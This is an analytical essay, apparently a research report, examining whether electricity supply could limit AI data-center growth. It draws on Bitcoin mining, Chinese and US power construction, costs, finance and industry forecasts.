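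Large power plants take more than half a year to build, so nearly all of this power must have come from existing plants. In Kazakhstan, much of it came from coal plants. In the United States, EIA tracked five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania that had produced little before miners arrived. Their combined output rose sharply from 2021. Two other mines, each able to use up to 500 MW, opened at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas. Smelters use so much electricity that their sites usually already have strong grid connections. The US share of the network rose from 3.4% in January 2020 to 37.8% in January 2022, so the power used by US mining grew from about 0.3 GW to 4 GW.

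Even so, miners ran short of sites. Neumueller cites evidence that the ban caused such a severe shortage of hosting space that even new machines sat in warehouses, though their owners had every reason to run them. *Factors determining maximum energy consumption of Bitcoin miners* (2021) gives the Cambridge estimate for June 15, 2021 as 90 TWh a year, with an upper bound of 226 TWh. The upper bound assumes that every miner uses the least efficient machine that is still profitable, so mining could have profitably used about 26 GW at a time when it used about 10 GW. Part of this gap was due to a shortage of machines rather than sites. But the episode is still evidence of delays as well as speed, because miners found 3 GW quickly and would have used more.

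### How AI sites differ

The 34 large US mines ranged from 38 to 450 MW, with a median of 100 MW. The chips at Colossus 2 alone need about 12 times the median. A mining site is also much simpler, since each machine guesses independently and the site needs only a modest internet connection. Operators often stack the machines in shipping containers that a truck can move. IEA's *Bitcoin energy use* describes mining as a "highly mobile industry".

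Miners can also avoid most of their cash operating costs when they shut down for an hour, because electricity makes up more than 80% of those costs. The surveyed miners' median cost, including everything they counted, was $55.50 per megawatt-hour. An AI company that shuts down wastes about $660 worth of hardware life for every megawatt-hour it doesn't use, so it has a much stronger reason to insist on power at all hours.

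This difference matters less than it seems, because miners rarely stop for the grid. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the companies it surveyed cut their electricity use by 888 gigawatt-hours in 2023. If they also made up about half of the network that year, this was only 1.5% of their use. In the Duke study's optimistic estimate, cuts of 1% would make room for 126 GW of new demand. An AI company wouldn't have to be much more flexible than miners have been, though it would have to promise the utility that it will cut back when asked.

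Bitcoin miners have relied on the grid more than their reputation suggests. About a quarter of the surveyed companies used some off-grid power, but it supplied only 8% of total power, or about 1.2 GW across the network. Bitcoin mining is therefore weak evidence that on-site generation can grow quickly, and xAI's turbines are better evidence. Mining is stronger evidence that the grid has small pockets of unused power that a determined buyer can find.

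Those pockets may already have been getting scarce in 2024. In the survey, 47% of miners rated a lack of places to deploy machines as a high or more severe constraint on growth, compared with 45% for logistical problems such as late deliveries. The network was then using about 16 GW. AI companies need far more power, and they are looking for sites after miners have taken many of the easiest ones.

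AI is adding about 20 GW of electricity demand this year. That is about seven times what Bitcoin mining added per year on average between 2021 and 2024, and nearly as much as mining's total growth since it began.

### Turning mines into AI data centers

AI companies can also take over miners' grid connections. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* reports that miners are idling machines to free up power for AI chips. They are doing this partly because mining returns are poor, not simply because AI companies can outbid them.

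Core Scientific, for example, ran seven of the 34 large mines, totaling 814 MW. By early 2025 it had agreed to provide about 590 MW of IT power to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, for about $10.2 billion over 12 years. That is about $1.4 million a year per megawatt, and CoreWeave also pays for the electricity and the chips. Mining brought in much less at the end of 2024, when a coin was worth $93,390 and the reward was 3.125 coins per block. The whole network earned about $730,000 a year per megawatt before fees. After paying for electricity at the median price of $45 per megawatt-hour, a typical miner would have had about $340,000 per megawatt left for machines, staff and profit.

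The rent also covers buildings and cooling, so the connection alone is worth less than $1.4 million a year per megawatt. But an AI developer that needs power soon might pay a lot for it. A 100 MW connection can power about $2.3 billion of AI hardware. If that hardware lasts four years and would otherwise wait a year for power, the connection saves a quarter of the hardware's useful life, worth nearly $600 million.

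TheEnergyMag reports that at the end of 2025, only about 10% of the miners in Cambridge's newer survey had given any power to AI or similar computing, although more than 40% of the rest were definitely exploring it. The main obstacle was the capital required. A mine may have a grid connection but lack the fiber, water, cooling or reliability that AI servers need. *Bitcoin Mining's AI Pivot* (insights4vc, 2026) is more positive and describes leases worth billions of dollars, but insights4vc is an investment newsletter, and a signed lease does not mean that a data center is already operating.

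Converting Bitcoin mines to AI could free up a useful but limited amount of power. If the United States still has 38% of the network, its miners use about 8 GW. Giving that power to AI would cover about four months of growth in US AI capacity at the recent rate of 90% a year. Converting every Bitcoin mine in the world would cover a little more than a year of growth in world AI capacity at this year's pace.

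Bitcoin mining suggests that a single laboratory could quickly find enough power for its research. At current shares, OpenAI and Anthropic will each use about 3 GW for research at the end of 2026, roughly the amount of power that miners found outside China within half a year. Most automated research could run on sites the size of a typical mine, and a laboratory can pay far more for power than a miner can. Mining is much weaker evidence that the AI industry as a whole could find power this quickly, because the 45 GW that AI would add next year at its recent growth rate is about twice what all Bitcoin miners use today.

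## How fast power supply could grow under greater pressure

At its recent growth rate, AI would add about 45 GW of capacity worldwide next year, which would draw roughly 32 GW on average. In 2025, China added that much power supply about every two months. Premise 3, that no source can supply the power fast enough, relies mostly on American construction times, but the United States has built much faster in the past.

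### New power plants in China and the United States

The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026) reports that China added 543 GW of capacity in 2025, including 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind. Most of the rest was coal and gas. The United States added 53 GW that year, its most since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Only 38 GW of that was power plants, and the rest was batteries.

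These totals overstate the new supply, because solar panels and wind turbines rarely run at full output. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that they made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but generated only 22% of its electricity that year. Since China used 10,368 TWh, they must have averaged about 16% of their maximum output. The last row of the table uses that figure for China. For the United States, it assumes that solar averages a quarter of its maximum output and wind a third. It assumes that other plants in both countries can run at full output.

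| New capacity, GW | China, 2025 | United States, 2025 | United States, 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 27 | 43 |
| Wind | 119 | under 6 | 12 |
| Other power plants | 109 | about 5 | 6 |
| Average output available | about 180 | about 14 | about 21 |

After the correction, both countries' figures are smaller, but China's is still about 13 times as large. China's electricity use grew by 5% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). That growth averages about 56 GW, so the new plants could supply about three times the added demand.

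The United States could also build faster than it does now. Developers added 58 GW in 2002, including 57 GW of gas, according to EIA data. They added about four times as much dependable power that year as in 2025. Lovins criticizes the boom that included 2002 for producing hundreds of power plants nobody needed, but speed matters more than waste to AI companies. Three years at the 2002 pace would add about 170 GW, while US AI data centers would need only about 100 GW more on average to keep growing 90% a year.

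The country couldn't repeat 2002 right away, because gas turbine manufacturers now make only about 40 GW a year for the whole world and would have to expand first.

### Why China has more power but less AI compute

Goldman Sachs predicts that China will have about 400 GW of spare power capacity by 2030, according to a newspaper article on Magzter. That is about three times the article's forecast of power demand from all the world's data centers by then. China still has far less AI compute than the United States because it lacks chips.

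*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study the Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, and estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its IT power at 170 MW. That power is 18% of the 946 MW Colossus 2 had in early November, so Huawei's chips need about 2.5 times as much power for the same computation.

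Horinger also grew slowly. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and almost three years later the site had reached 170 MW. Several American companies have built gigawatt sites in less time, on a grid with much less spare power. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power to double by early 2028 but its compute to grow by only about 75%.

China's chip shortage comes mainly from US export controls, which block it from buying the best chips and the machines to make them. Huawei is especially short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But by then Nvidia will also get about 9 times as much computation from each gigabyte, so its output of computing capacity will be about 100 times Huawei's.

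If the United States relaxed its chip export controls, China could power the imported chips almost immediately. *China's AI chip deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The chips would need about 4 GW, at 1.4 kilowatts each including overhead, and China added that much supply every nine days in 2025.

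Much of China's surplus power is far from where companies want it. The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* describes how hard it is to move electricity from western China to AI companies and factories in the east. China plans more than 420 GW of west-to-east transmission by 2030. It has also moved data centers west, but slow data links have made many of them less useful. Slow links should matter less for automated research.

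China is good evidence that power plants don't have to take five years to build, but that doesn't help an American laboratory that needs power next year. The laboratory can't build a grid like China's in that time, and the US government restricts which chips the laboratory can send to China.

### The Gulf states and the war with Iran

The Gulf states seemed to offer a way around this problem, because they have energy and money, and the United States was willing to let them have chips. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American technology companies.

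Six people told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plan for the Abu Dhabi campus after Iranian attacks in the region (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). War broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel in February 2026, and Iran attacked Gulf countries that host American forces. Its drones hit three Amazon data centers in the region in March, and in April its armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus. The first gigawatt will probably still be built on the original site, with extra protection, and the first 200 MW is due this year. The rest will probably be spread around the country, with air defenses and some buildings underground. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

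The war also stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) reports that gas prices rose about 70% in Europe and Asia. Prices stayed flat in the United States because its export terminals were already at capacity, so foreign buyers could not buy more of its gas.

Epoch AI expects the Iran war to have little effect on total AI compute, partly because the Gulf was unlikely to host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers anyway. The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* predicts that the Gulf states will keep building. But a developer who moves abroad to avoid a five-year wait may now have to arrange missile defense and war insurance, which also take time.

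### Emergency construction

Governments have built energy projects much faster in emergencies, usually by suspending the rules that protect neighbors and the environment. During the Second World War, the US Army built a 238 MW coal-fired power plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to supply a factory that enriched uranium for atomic bombs. Construction began in mid-1943, and the plant first generated electricity in the spring of 1944. The government took the land for the Oak Ridge site by compulsory purchase and gave some families only a few weeks to leave. It also put the project's equipment orders ahead of civilian ones, and it held no public hearings because the project was secret.

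Germany acted almost as quickly after Russia cut its gas supply in 2022. That May, parliament limited legal challenges to new gas import terminals and let them skip the usual environmental impact assessment. The first one, at Wilhelmshaven, opened in December after about 200 days of construction. It could import about 5 billion cubic meters of gas a year, enough for roughly 3 GW of power plants. But its most complicated part was a ship that already existed, just as xAI's quick start at Southaven relied on existing turbines.

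A government can waive a hearing in a day, but turbines still take time to make. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, looked at how quickly factories have responded to sudden demand. Growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War. Artillery shell production in the United States and Europe went from almost no growth to growing 1.7-fold a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. Wartime production of synthetic rubber grew even faster, but the industry still took four years to build from almost nothing.

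Building new factories causes much of the initial delay. Denain and Rivière estimate that it takes at least two years in most Western countries but as little as six to nine months in China. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months.

If gas turbine manufacturers spent two years building factories and then increased output as quickly as shell manufacturers did, world production would rise from about 40 to almost 200 GW a year by the end of the fifth year. This is probably optimistic, since turbine blades are much harder to make than shells. Even at this rate, the extra turbines would come too late for a two-year intelligence explosion, though they could make a big difference to one that took five years or more.

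### AI that helps build its own power supply

If AI can speed up AI research, it may also speed up the work of supplying electricity. Paperwork is the easiest part to speed up. Grid studies are mostly computer modeling, and AI could also design substations and help with permits by drafting and checking applications. But a new US power plant still takes about three years after its grid studies are finished, and AI has to speed up physical work to shorten that time significantly.

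*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organization Forethought, describes how that might happen in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, telling them what to build and how. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers, and factories run by AI make more robots and more factories. With current physical technology, this system could double about once a year.
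3. Very small machines build things from the molecular level up. By analogy with living cells, these might double in days or weeks.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, tests the yearly doubling against data on American industry. He uses government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work, that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and that the economy reinvests everything it can. Under these assumptions, output doubles roughly every year. Today's economy can't grow this fast because it would lack workers for the extra factories.

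Electricity would lag behind at first. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the transition from today's economy and finds that machinery and metals double within months, while utilities are the slowest of the key sectors. Utilities already make up a large part of the economy, so there is less to divert from other uses, and power plants need a lot of equipment for what they produce. The table shows how many years after full automation US utilities would reach each multiple of their current output, assuming no construction delays.

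| How intensively the economy uses its equipment | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Realistic construction delays raise the 2.4 years to about 4. If people also consume half of what the economy produces, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

AI could expand substantially in less than the four years it would take to double the whole country's electricity supply. The United States generates about 460 GW on average, so a 10% increase would add 46 GW. That is enough for about 65 GW of new AI capacity, more than twice what the country has now.

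The larger problem is that Binder's timeline starts only when AI and robots can do all physical work. A software-only explosion could begin earlier and end before robots had built many power plants. The feedback would then do little to start the explosion, but it could keep power from limiting what came afterward.

### Mines, courts and neighbors

Critics object that many steps in building a power plant don't get faster when research does. Concrete has to cure, miners have to reach the ore, judges have to hear both sides, and residents may refuse the project. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* rejects forecasts of explosive economic growth but still expects an intelligence explosion. These positions are compatible because an AI system can become much more capable without the economy doubling every year.

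Binder replies to several versions of the objection. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth very little. One reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* disagrees, calculating that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the economy's entire output. Binder also argues that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could help. If one state or country bans the robots, others will allow them and get rich.

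The replies about mining and human labor are fairly convincing. The reply about regulation is much more convincing over twenty years than over two. Binder argues that a few years of delay hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but premise 3 is about whether power arrives in time, and a delay of a few years could outlast the whole intelligence explosion. Competition between states would also take time to work, because a developer who leaves a hostile county has to start again elsewhere.

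Courts may slow construction less than critics expect, because they often act after something has been built, as with xAI's turbines. A company that expects enormous profits, or a government that fears losing a race, might build first and accept the penalty. The critics' objection is strongest for projects that need permission in advance, such as long transmission lines.

### How far away the physical ceiling is

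AI data centers now draw about 35 GW on average, assuming 50 GW of capacity and 70% utilization. The table compares this with much larger energy flows and shows how long AI would take to reach each one if its power use kept growing 1.9-fold a year. The figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

| | Average power | Multiple of AI's present draw | Years at 1.9-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
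| World electricity generation | 3,700 GW | 100 | 7 |
| World energy use of all kinds | 18,000 GW | 500 | 10 |
| Solar panels covering all land | 6 million GW | 170,000 | 19 |
| Sunlight reaching the land | 25 million GW | 700,000 | 21 |

Materials would run short before solar panels covered all the land. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder calculates that his design for a very light solar power system would exhaust today's known reserves of iodine and cesium at around 100,000 GW. That is almost 3,000 times the power AI uses now. The limit could be higher, because other designs could avoid cesium and seawater contains more iodine.

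The same design gives a rough upper limit on speed. Its panels would last only about a year, so they could be very thin. A system with storage and 1,000 km of transmission would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After allowing for the factories and supply delays, Binder estimates that the system could double in about 16 days. That speed would require a type of solar cell that no one yet makes at scale, and robots to do nearly all the work. With today's solar technology and the same robots, his model gives a doubling time of almost a year and a half.

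## Electricity's small share of costs and whether power is the binding limit

Electricity accounts for only about 7% of the cost of owning and running a large AI data center. Some analysts therefore conclude that companies that can afford the chips will pay whatever it takes to power them, so power won't hold AI back for long. If they are right, premise 3 is false. Critics reply that a cheap input can still stop production when nobody can get enough of it.

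### The yearly cost of a gigawatt

At $70 per megawatt-hour, a constant draw of one gigawatt costs about $0.6 billion a year. Epoch AI's newest cost model gives almost the same figure, about $590 million a year, for a typical American site with 1 GW of IT power. In the model, cooling and other overhead add 14% to power use and the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, so the site uses about 7.1 million megawatt-hours a year, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

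The whole site costs $8.5 billion a year, mostly for servers and networking. To turn a purchase price into a yearly cost, Epoch AI multiplies it by 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. A billion dollars' worth of servers therefore costs $240 million a year. This is more than the $200 million from dividing the price by a five-year life, because it includes the return that investors expect.

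The table shows how the site's total cost would change if only the price of electricity rose.

| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity bill | Total yearly cost | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 cents (now) | $0.6 billion | $8.5 billion | – |
| 17 cents (double) | $1.2 billion | $9.1 billion | 7% |
| 42 cents (five times) | $3.0 billion | $10.9 billion | 28% |
| 83 cents (ten times) | $5.9 billion | $13.8 billion | 63% |

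The price of electricity would have to rise about fifteenfold to double the cost of the site. Using solar panels with batteries, at roughly $118 per megawatt-hour, would raise the site's cost by only about 3%.

Other estimates differ, but electricity remains a small part of the total cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites an estimate of $1.3 billion a year from the research firm Bernstein, which assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and constant full power. That would make electricity about a seventh of the total in Epoch AI's model.

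The total cost depends more on how long the chips last than on the price of power. If IT equipment lasts three years, Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year and electricity falls below 5% of it. If it lasts seven, the total is $7 billion and electricity's share is a little over 8%. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses three years because data center chips often last only that long. An intelligence explosion could shorten chips' useful life by producing better ones sooner, or lengthen it by producing software that gets more out of old ones.

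### The argument that money will find power

In December 2025 Epoch AI published *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* by Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Because electricity is such a small part of the cost, they say, AI companies can pay far more than the usual price for it and will therefore find sellers.

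The argument requires only that some power sources be quick to obtain, even if they are expensive. The grid itself doesn't have to get any faster. Such sources include small gas turbines, solar panels with batteries, and grid connections that the utility can interrupt. Most industries avoid them because electricity is too large a part of their costs, but an AI company can use all of them at once.

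The best evidence is that companies have already done this. Ostrovsky makes the same argument, noting that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* notes that the generators xAI rented cost far more to run per unit of electricity than a large power plant on the grid. CSIS draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same case, arguing that developers value speed far above price because power is so hard to get, with waits of up to seven years in northern Virginia.

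Epoch AI made a similar cost calculation in its 2024 report, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* If developers paid for new gas plants that capture 95% of their carbon dioxide, at about $2,500 per kilowatt, the plants, fuel and operation would add around 20% to the cost of their H100 chips. Yet the report ranked power as the constraint likely to bind first. Transmission lines took about ten years, grid connections five and transformers up to two, and Epoch didn't know whether money could shorten those waits.

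So Epoch AI reached different conclusions from much the same fact about costs. Whether power is the binding limit depends on how much extra power a higher price brings, and how soon.

### Why a cheap input can be very valuable

Economists often use an input's share of costs to estimate its importance. If electricity is 7% of costs, a 1% cut in electricity use should reduce output by about 0.07%. This rule works for small changes when a company can buy as much of each input as it likes at the going price, because the company then keeps buying electricity until one more megawatt-hour is worth what it costs.

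The rule fails when a company can't buy more. Suppose a site has enough chips to use one gigawatt but the utility supplies only 900 MW. The cost-share rule predicts that losing 10% of the power would reduce computation by 0.7%. But if each chip needs a fixed amount of power, the owner has to switch off a tenth of them and loses 10% of the computation. (The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because the owner could run all the chips more slowly instead.)

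Chips and power are complements here, so equipment without power sits idle. Idle equipment that would draw one megawatt costs its owner about $7.9 million a year, even with no electricity bill. If the computation is worth at least what it normally costs, the owner should be willing to pay up to $8.5 million for the 7,100 megawatt-hours needed to run that equipment for a year. The shadow price of electricity, meaning the value of one more unit when supply is rationed, is therefore about $1,200 per megawatt-hour, or 14 times the market price.

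If a data center had spare power but no spare chips, the shadow price of electricity would be close to zero. The monthly bill would look the same if power were the limit instead, so nobody can tell from the bill alone whether power is holding a company back.

This objection is correct, but it also strengthens part of Epoch AI's argument, because a company with idle chips will pay even more for power than electricity's share of costs suggests. At $1,200 per megawatt-hour, it can outbid almost any other buyer. Bitcoin mining, for example, earned only about $83 per megawatt-hour before costs at the end of 2024.

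The argument is weaker for the industry as a whole. If turbine factories are full, an AI company that pays triple gets a turbine that would have gone to another buyer, and the number of turbines stays the same. Higher prices increase the power available to AI only when they bring idle power plants into use, lead other users to give up power, or fund new turbine factories. Regulators also stop AI companies from outbidding households.

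### What a year's delay costs

If a finished one-gigawatt site waits a year for power, its owner loses about $7.9 billion in equipment costs, or more than $12 billion if the chips last only three years. A private plant of small gas turbines, with enough capacity to run the cooling as well, would cost about $2.3 billion at $2,000 per kilowatt. The plant would pay for itself if it let the site open four months sooner, even if the owner then scrapped it.

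A developer that expects the delay can avoid much of this loss by buying the chips later, but it still loses sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and its capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 GW, which works out to about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May. If its capacity was then around 2.5 GW, consistent with growth from 1.4 GW to the 5–6 GW that forecasters expect by the end of the year, it earned about $19 billion a year per gigawatt.

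Customers would probably have bought the extra capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers weren't keeping pace with demand and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. A year's delay to one gigawatt could therefore cost a leading laboratory $13 billion to $19 billion in sales, while letting it avoid or postpone about $8.5 billion in costs. New customers might pay less than existing ones, which would lower the estimate. But a large part of today's capacity is used for research, which brings in no sales directly, so a gigawatt used only for customers might earn more.

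Neither figure includes the value of getting research results first. A laboratory that believed an intelligence explosion had begun might pay many times more to avoid waiting a year.

### Whether chips or power are scarcer

An input is the binding constraint if more of it would immediately raise output. If AI companies suddenly received 5 GW of empty buildings with working grid connections, their compute would jump only if they already had unused chips. Receiving 5 GW worth of chips instead would help immediately only if they had buildings with enough spare power to run them.

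In March 2025, CSIS wrote that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had. More recent evidence shows buyers waiting for chips. A November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. SuperDataScience's *SDS 992* lists overlapping shortages of AI processors, memory, ordinary processors and electricity. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out through mid-2026, and demand for high-bandwidth memory had grown fivefold since 2023.

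A company has little reason to queue for chips that it can't power, but it may be ordering for a site that opens next year, so sold-out chips don't prove that power is plentiful today. Companies also plan their purchases of chips, buildings and power together. If they expect to get only two gigawatts of power, they order two gigawatts' worth of chips, so power can be the limit without a large pile of idle chips appearing.

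According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and computation per watt rises 40% a year, the electrical power that new chips need will grow about 1.8-fold a year. So even if chips are the tighter limit now, electrical power could become the tighter limit within a few years.

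Rents are another clue. If power were the only scarce input, the owner of a building with a working connection could charge nearly the full $7.9 million a year that idle equipment costs per megawatt. CoreWeave agreed to pay Core Scientific about $1.4 million per megawatt a year for space in converted Bitcoin mines. The five new data centers in Epoch AI's financing study carry about $10.6 million of debt per megawatt, and at 13% a year, a building at that price also costs about $1.4 million a year. This suggests that the rent includes little or nothing extra for the scarcity of power. However, converting a Bitcoin mine may well be much cheaper than building from scratch, in which case the rent could include such a premium. The deal dates from early 2025 or before, and connections have probably become more valuable since.

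In contrast, Nvidia keeps well over half the price of its chips as gross profit. Some of that reflects its lack of close competitors, but buyers wouldn't pay such prices if they had too few places to run the chips.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects chips and memory to be the main limits by 2030. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* summarizes his views, reporting that he thinks the United States can add 20 GW of power a year and that "scaling power in the US will not be a problem". At the recent growth rate of 90% a year, US AI capacity would grow by about 22 GW next year and 43 GW the year after. Adding 20 GW a year would nearly meet the first year's need but less than half of the second's. Patel's view is therefore consistent only if something else, such as chips, slows growth first.

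### Whether money could run out first

Finance is harder to dismiss as a limit than electricity because it covers the whole cost of a site. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. Anthropic's recent deals suggest a similar figure of roughly $45 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt for a little over a gigawatt of TPU systems, and the buildings add about $10.6 billion per gigawatt.

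Epoch AI's study of these deals concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors still lent nearly the full $50 billion because larger companies took on part of the risk. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the equipment debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Google gave similar support for the buildings.

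Lenders who went without Broadcom's promise wanted 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt. On the full $34.5 billion, that difference would cost about $950 million a year. Losing a good guarantor could therefore cost a gigawatt site more than a doubling of its electricity price would. (Part of the difference reflects the fact that the protected lenders also get their money back first.)

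The same study contains some evidence that power is scarce. According to the study, Anthropic's partners worked with several developers partly because each already controlled sites with large grid connections and finished studies, which an empty piece of land lacks. Three of the five sites, with 58% of the capacity, belong to companies that began as Bitcoin miners.

The Information instead describes capital as the main bottleneck, in an article about a panel with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. All three companies rent out AI chips and need outside money to buy them. They borrow on worse terms than Google or Microsoft, so they would notice a shortage of capital first. But the largest companies are also approaching the limits of their own income. Epoch AI expected the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations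 in the third quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects investment of $770 billion this year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. At $45 billion per gigawatt, $770 billion buys about 17 GW, close to the 20 GW that AI is adding this year. A trillion dollars buys about 22 GW. If companies outside that total add capacity in the same proportion as this year, the world would gain about 26 GW in 2027.

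That would be growth of about 50%, far below the 90% a year at which AI would add 45 GW. Adding that much would cost around $2 trillion. On these numbers, limits on spending would slow AI's growth to roughly the rate that new grid plants alone might support in the United States, even if every new site had power available.

The calculation is rough, since some of this investment has nothing to do with AI and much of it pays for sites that open a year or more later. The spending projection could also be low because companies expect a power shortage, in which case it isn't independent evidence. Still, spending has followed the trend so far, with companies spending $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 against Epoch AI's projection of $155.1 billion. If power shortages were already limiting investment, spending would probably have fallen below the projection.

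### Electricians and late buildings

An input with a small share of costs can still delay a data center, as labor can. Running a data center takes so few people that Bernstein treats their wages as negligible. But a site can't open until electricians have wired it, and an opinion article in the Washington Examiner puts openings for electricians in the United States at 81,000 a year. Higher wages can attract electricians from other projects fairly quickly, but training new ones takes years.

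Projects also open late for reasons that are hard to separate. OpenAI's developer in Abilene, Texas, expected to finish all 1.2 GW by mid-2026, but Epoch AI counted only 0.3 GW in operation in April. When the eighth building's frame went up, The Information reported that much work remained before anyone could install chips, which suggests ordinary construction was part of the delay.

Power limits the same site's later growth more clearly. Larry Ellison of Oracle, which rents the site's capacity to OpenAI, said it could grow to as many as 20 buildings. The Texas grid operator could power only eight until new transmission was ready. Power might therefore have had little effect on when the first eight buildings opened but still have prevented the other twelve.

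### Who calls power the bottleneck

Most industry leaders say power is a serious limit. Works in Progress quotes Huang's prediction that "every data center in the future will be power-limited" and says Mark Zuckerberg would have Meta build bigger if it could get the power. Rogelberg (2026) reports Elon Musk's warning that the United States could soon make more chips than it can power. Rui Ma, an expert on Chinese technology, says Microsoft's Satya Nadella has also called electricity the real bottleneck.

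These executives know their own sites better than outsiders do, but several would benefit if others believed them. A customer with limited power has a strong reason to buy Nvidia's newest, most efficient chips. Musk's Tesla sells solar equipment and batteries. Kathryn Burke of Marsh, which insures energy projects, told Fortune (2026) that power is "probably the number one, if not top five" bottleneck for US data centers.

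Anthropic is more optimistic. It rejects the view that the United States can't build enough energy and computing infrastructure in time, and argues that the executive branch could speed up construction without new laws. This position also suits its interests, because Anthropic is asking for faster permits and its case depends on people believing the shortage can be fixed.

Fortune (2025) reported Goldman Sachs's warning that the power bottleneck could severely limit the industry's growth. Goldman earns fees by arranging finance for power plants and data centers, so it benefits from a sense of urgency. But its own *Bridging the Gap* argues that flexible demand could prevent the crisis, because AI needs speed and scale more than perfect reliability.

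Goldman's figures on reliability support that argument. The industry grades data centers in tiers, the highest of which allows only 26 minutes of downtime a year and costs twice as much as the tier below it. The lowest tier requires data centers to be available 99.671% of the time, which allows almost 29 hours of downtime a year. The smallest cuts in the Duke study add up to the equivalent of 22 hours a year, which is less than the lowest tier allows.

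Epoch AI sells neither chips nor power, but it has a tie to the AI industry, since OpenAI funded its FrontierMath benchmark. A more important weakness is that its data leave out projects that never secured power. Ostrovsky acknowledges that a lack of grid connections has held AI companies back and says this is why they turned to on-site generation.

Part of the disagreement is about timescales. An executive who can't get power for a finished building this winter has a bottleneck, even if total capacity keeps growing to the end of the decade. Ostrovsky forecasts that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 and that the country will "probably" supply it. That could be right even if many sites have to wait a year for power, and a year's delay would matter a lot in an intelligence explosion that lasted two years.

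### How Epoch AI's 2024 forecast has done

The power section of *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* was about right on the size of individual sites but greatly underestimated how fast total capacity would grow.

| Forecast in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sites of 1–5 GW by 2030 | Two sites above 1 GW, and one of about 2.3 GW planned for 2028 |
| About 30 GW of US AI capacity in 2030 | About 25 GW |
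| Computation per watt grows 28% a year | About 40% a year |
| New power plants wait about five years to connect | Still about five years |

To forecast total capacity, Epoch AI assumed that the combined capacity of US data centers would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. It subtracted 60 GW for other uses, leaving 30 GW for AI. Starting from 3 GW at the end of 2023, AI capacity would grow 47% a year and reach about 10 GW at the end of 2026.

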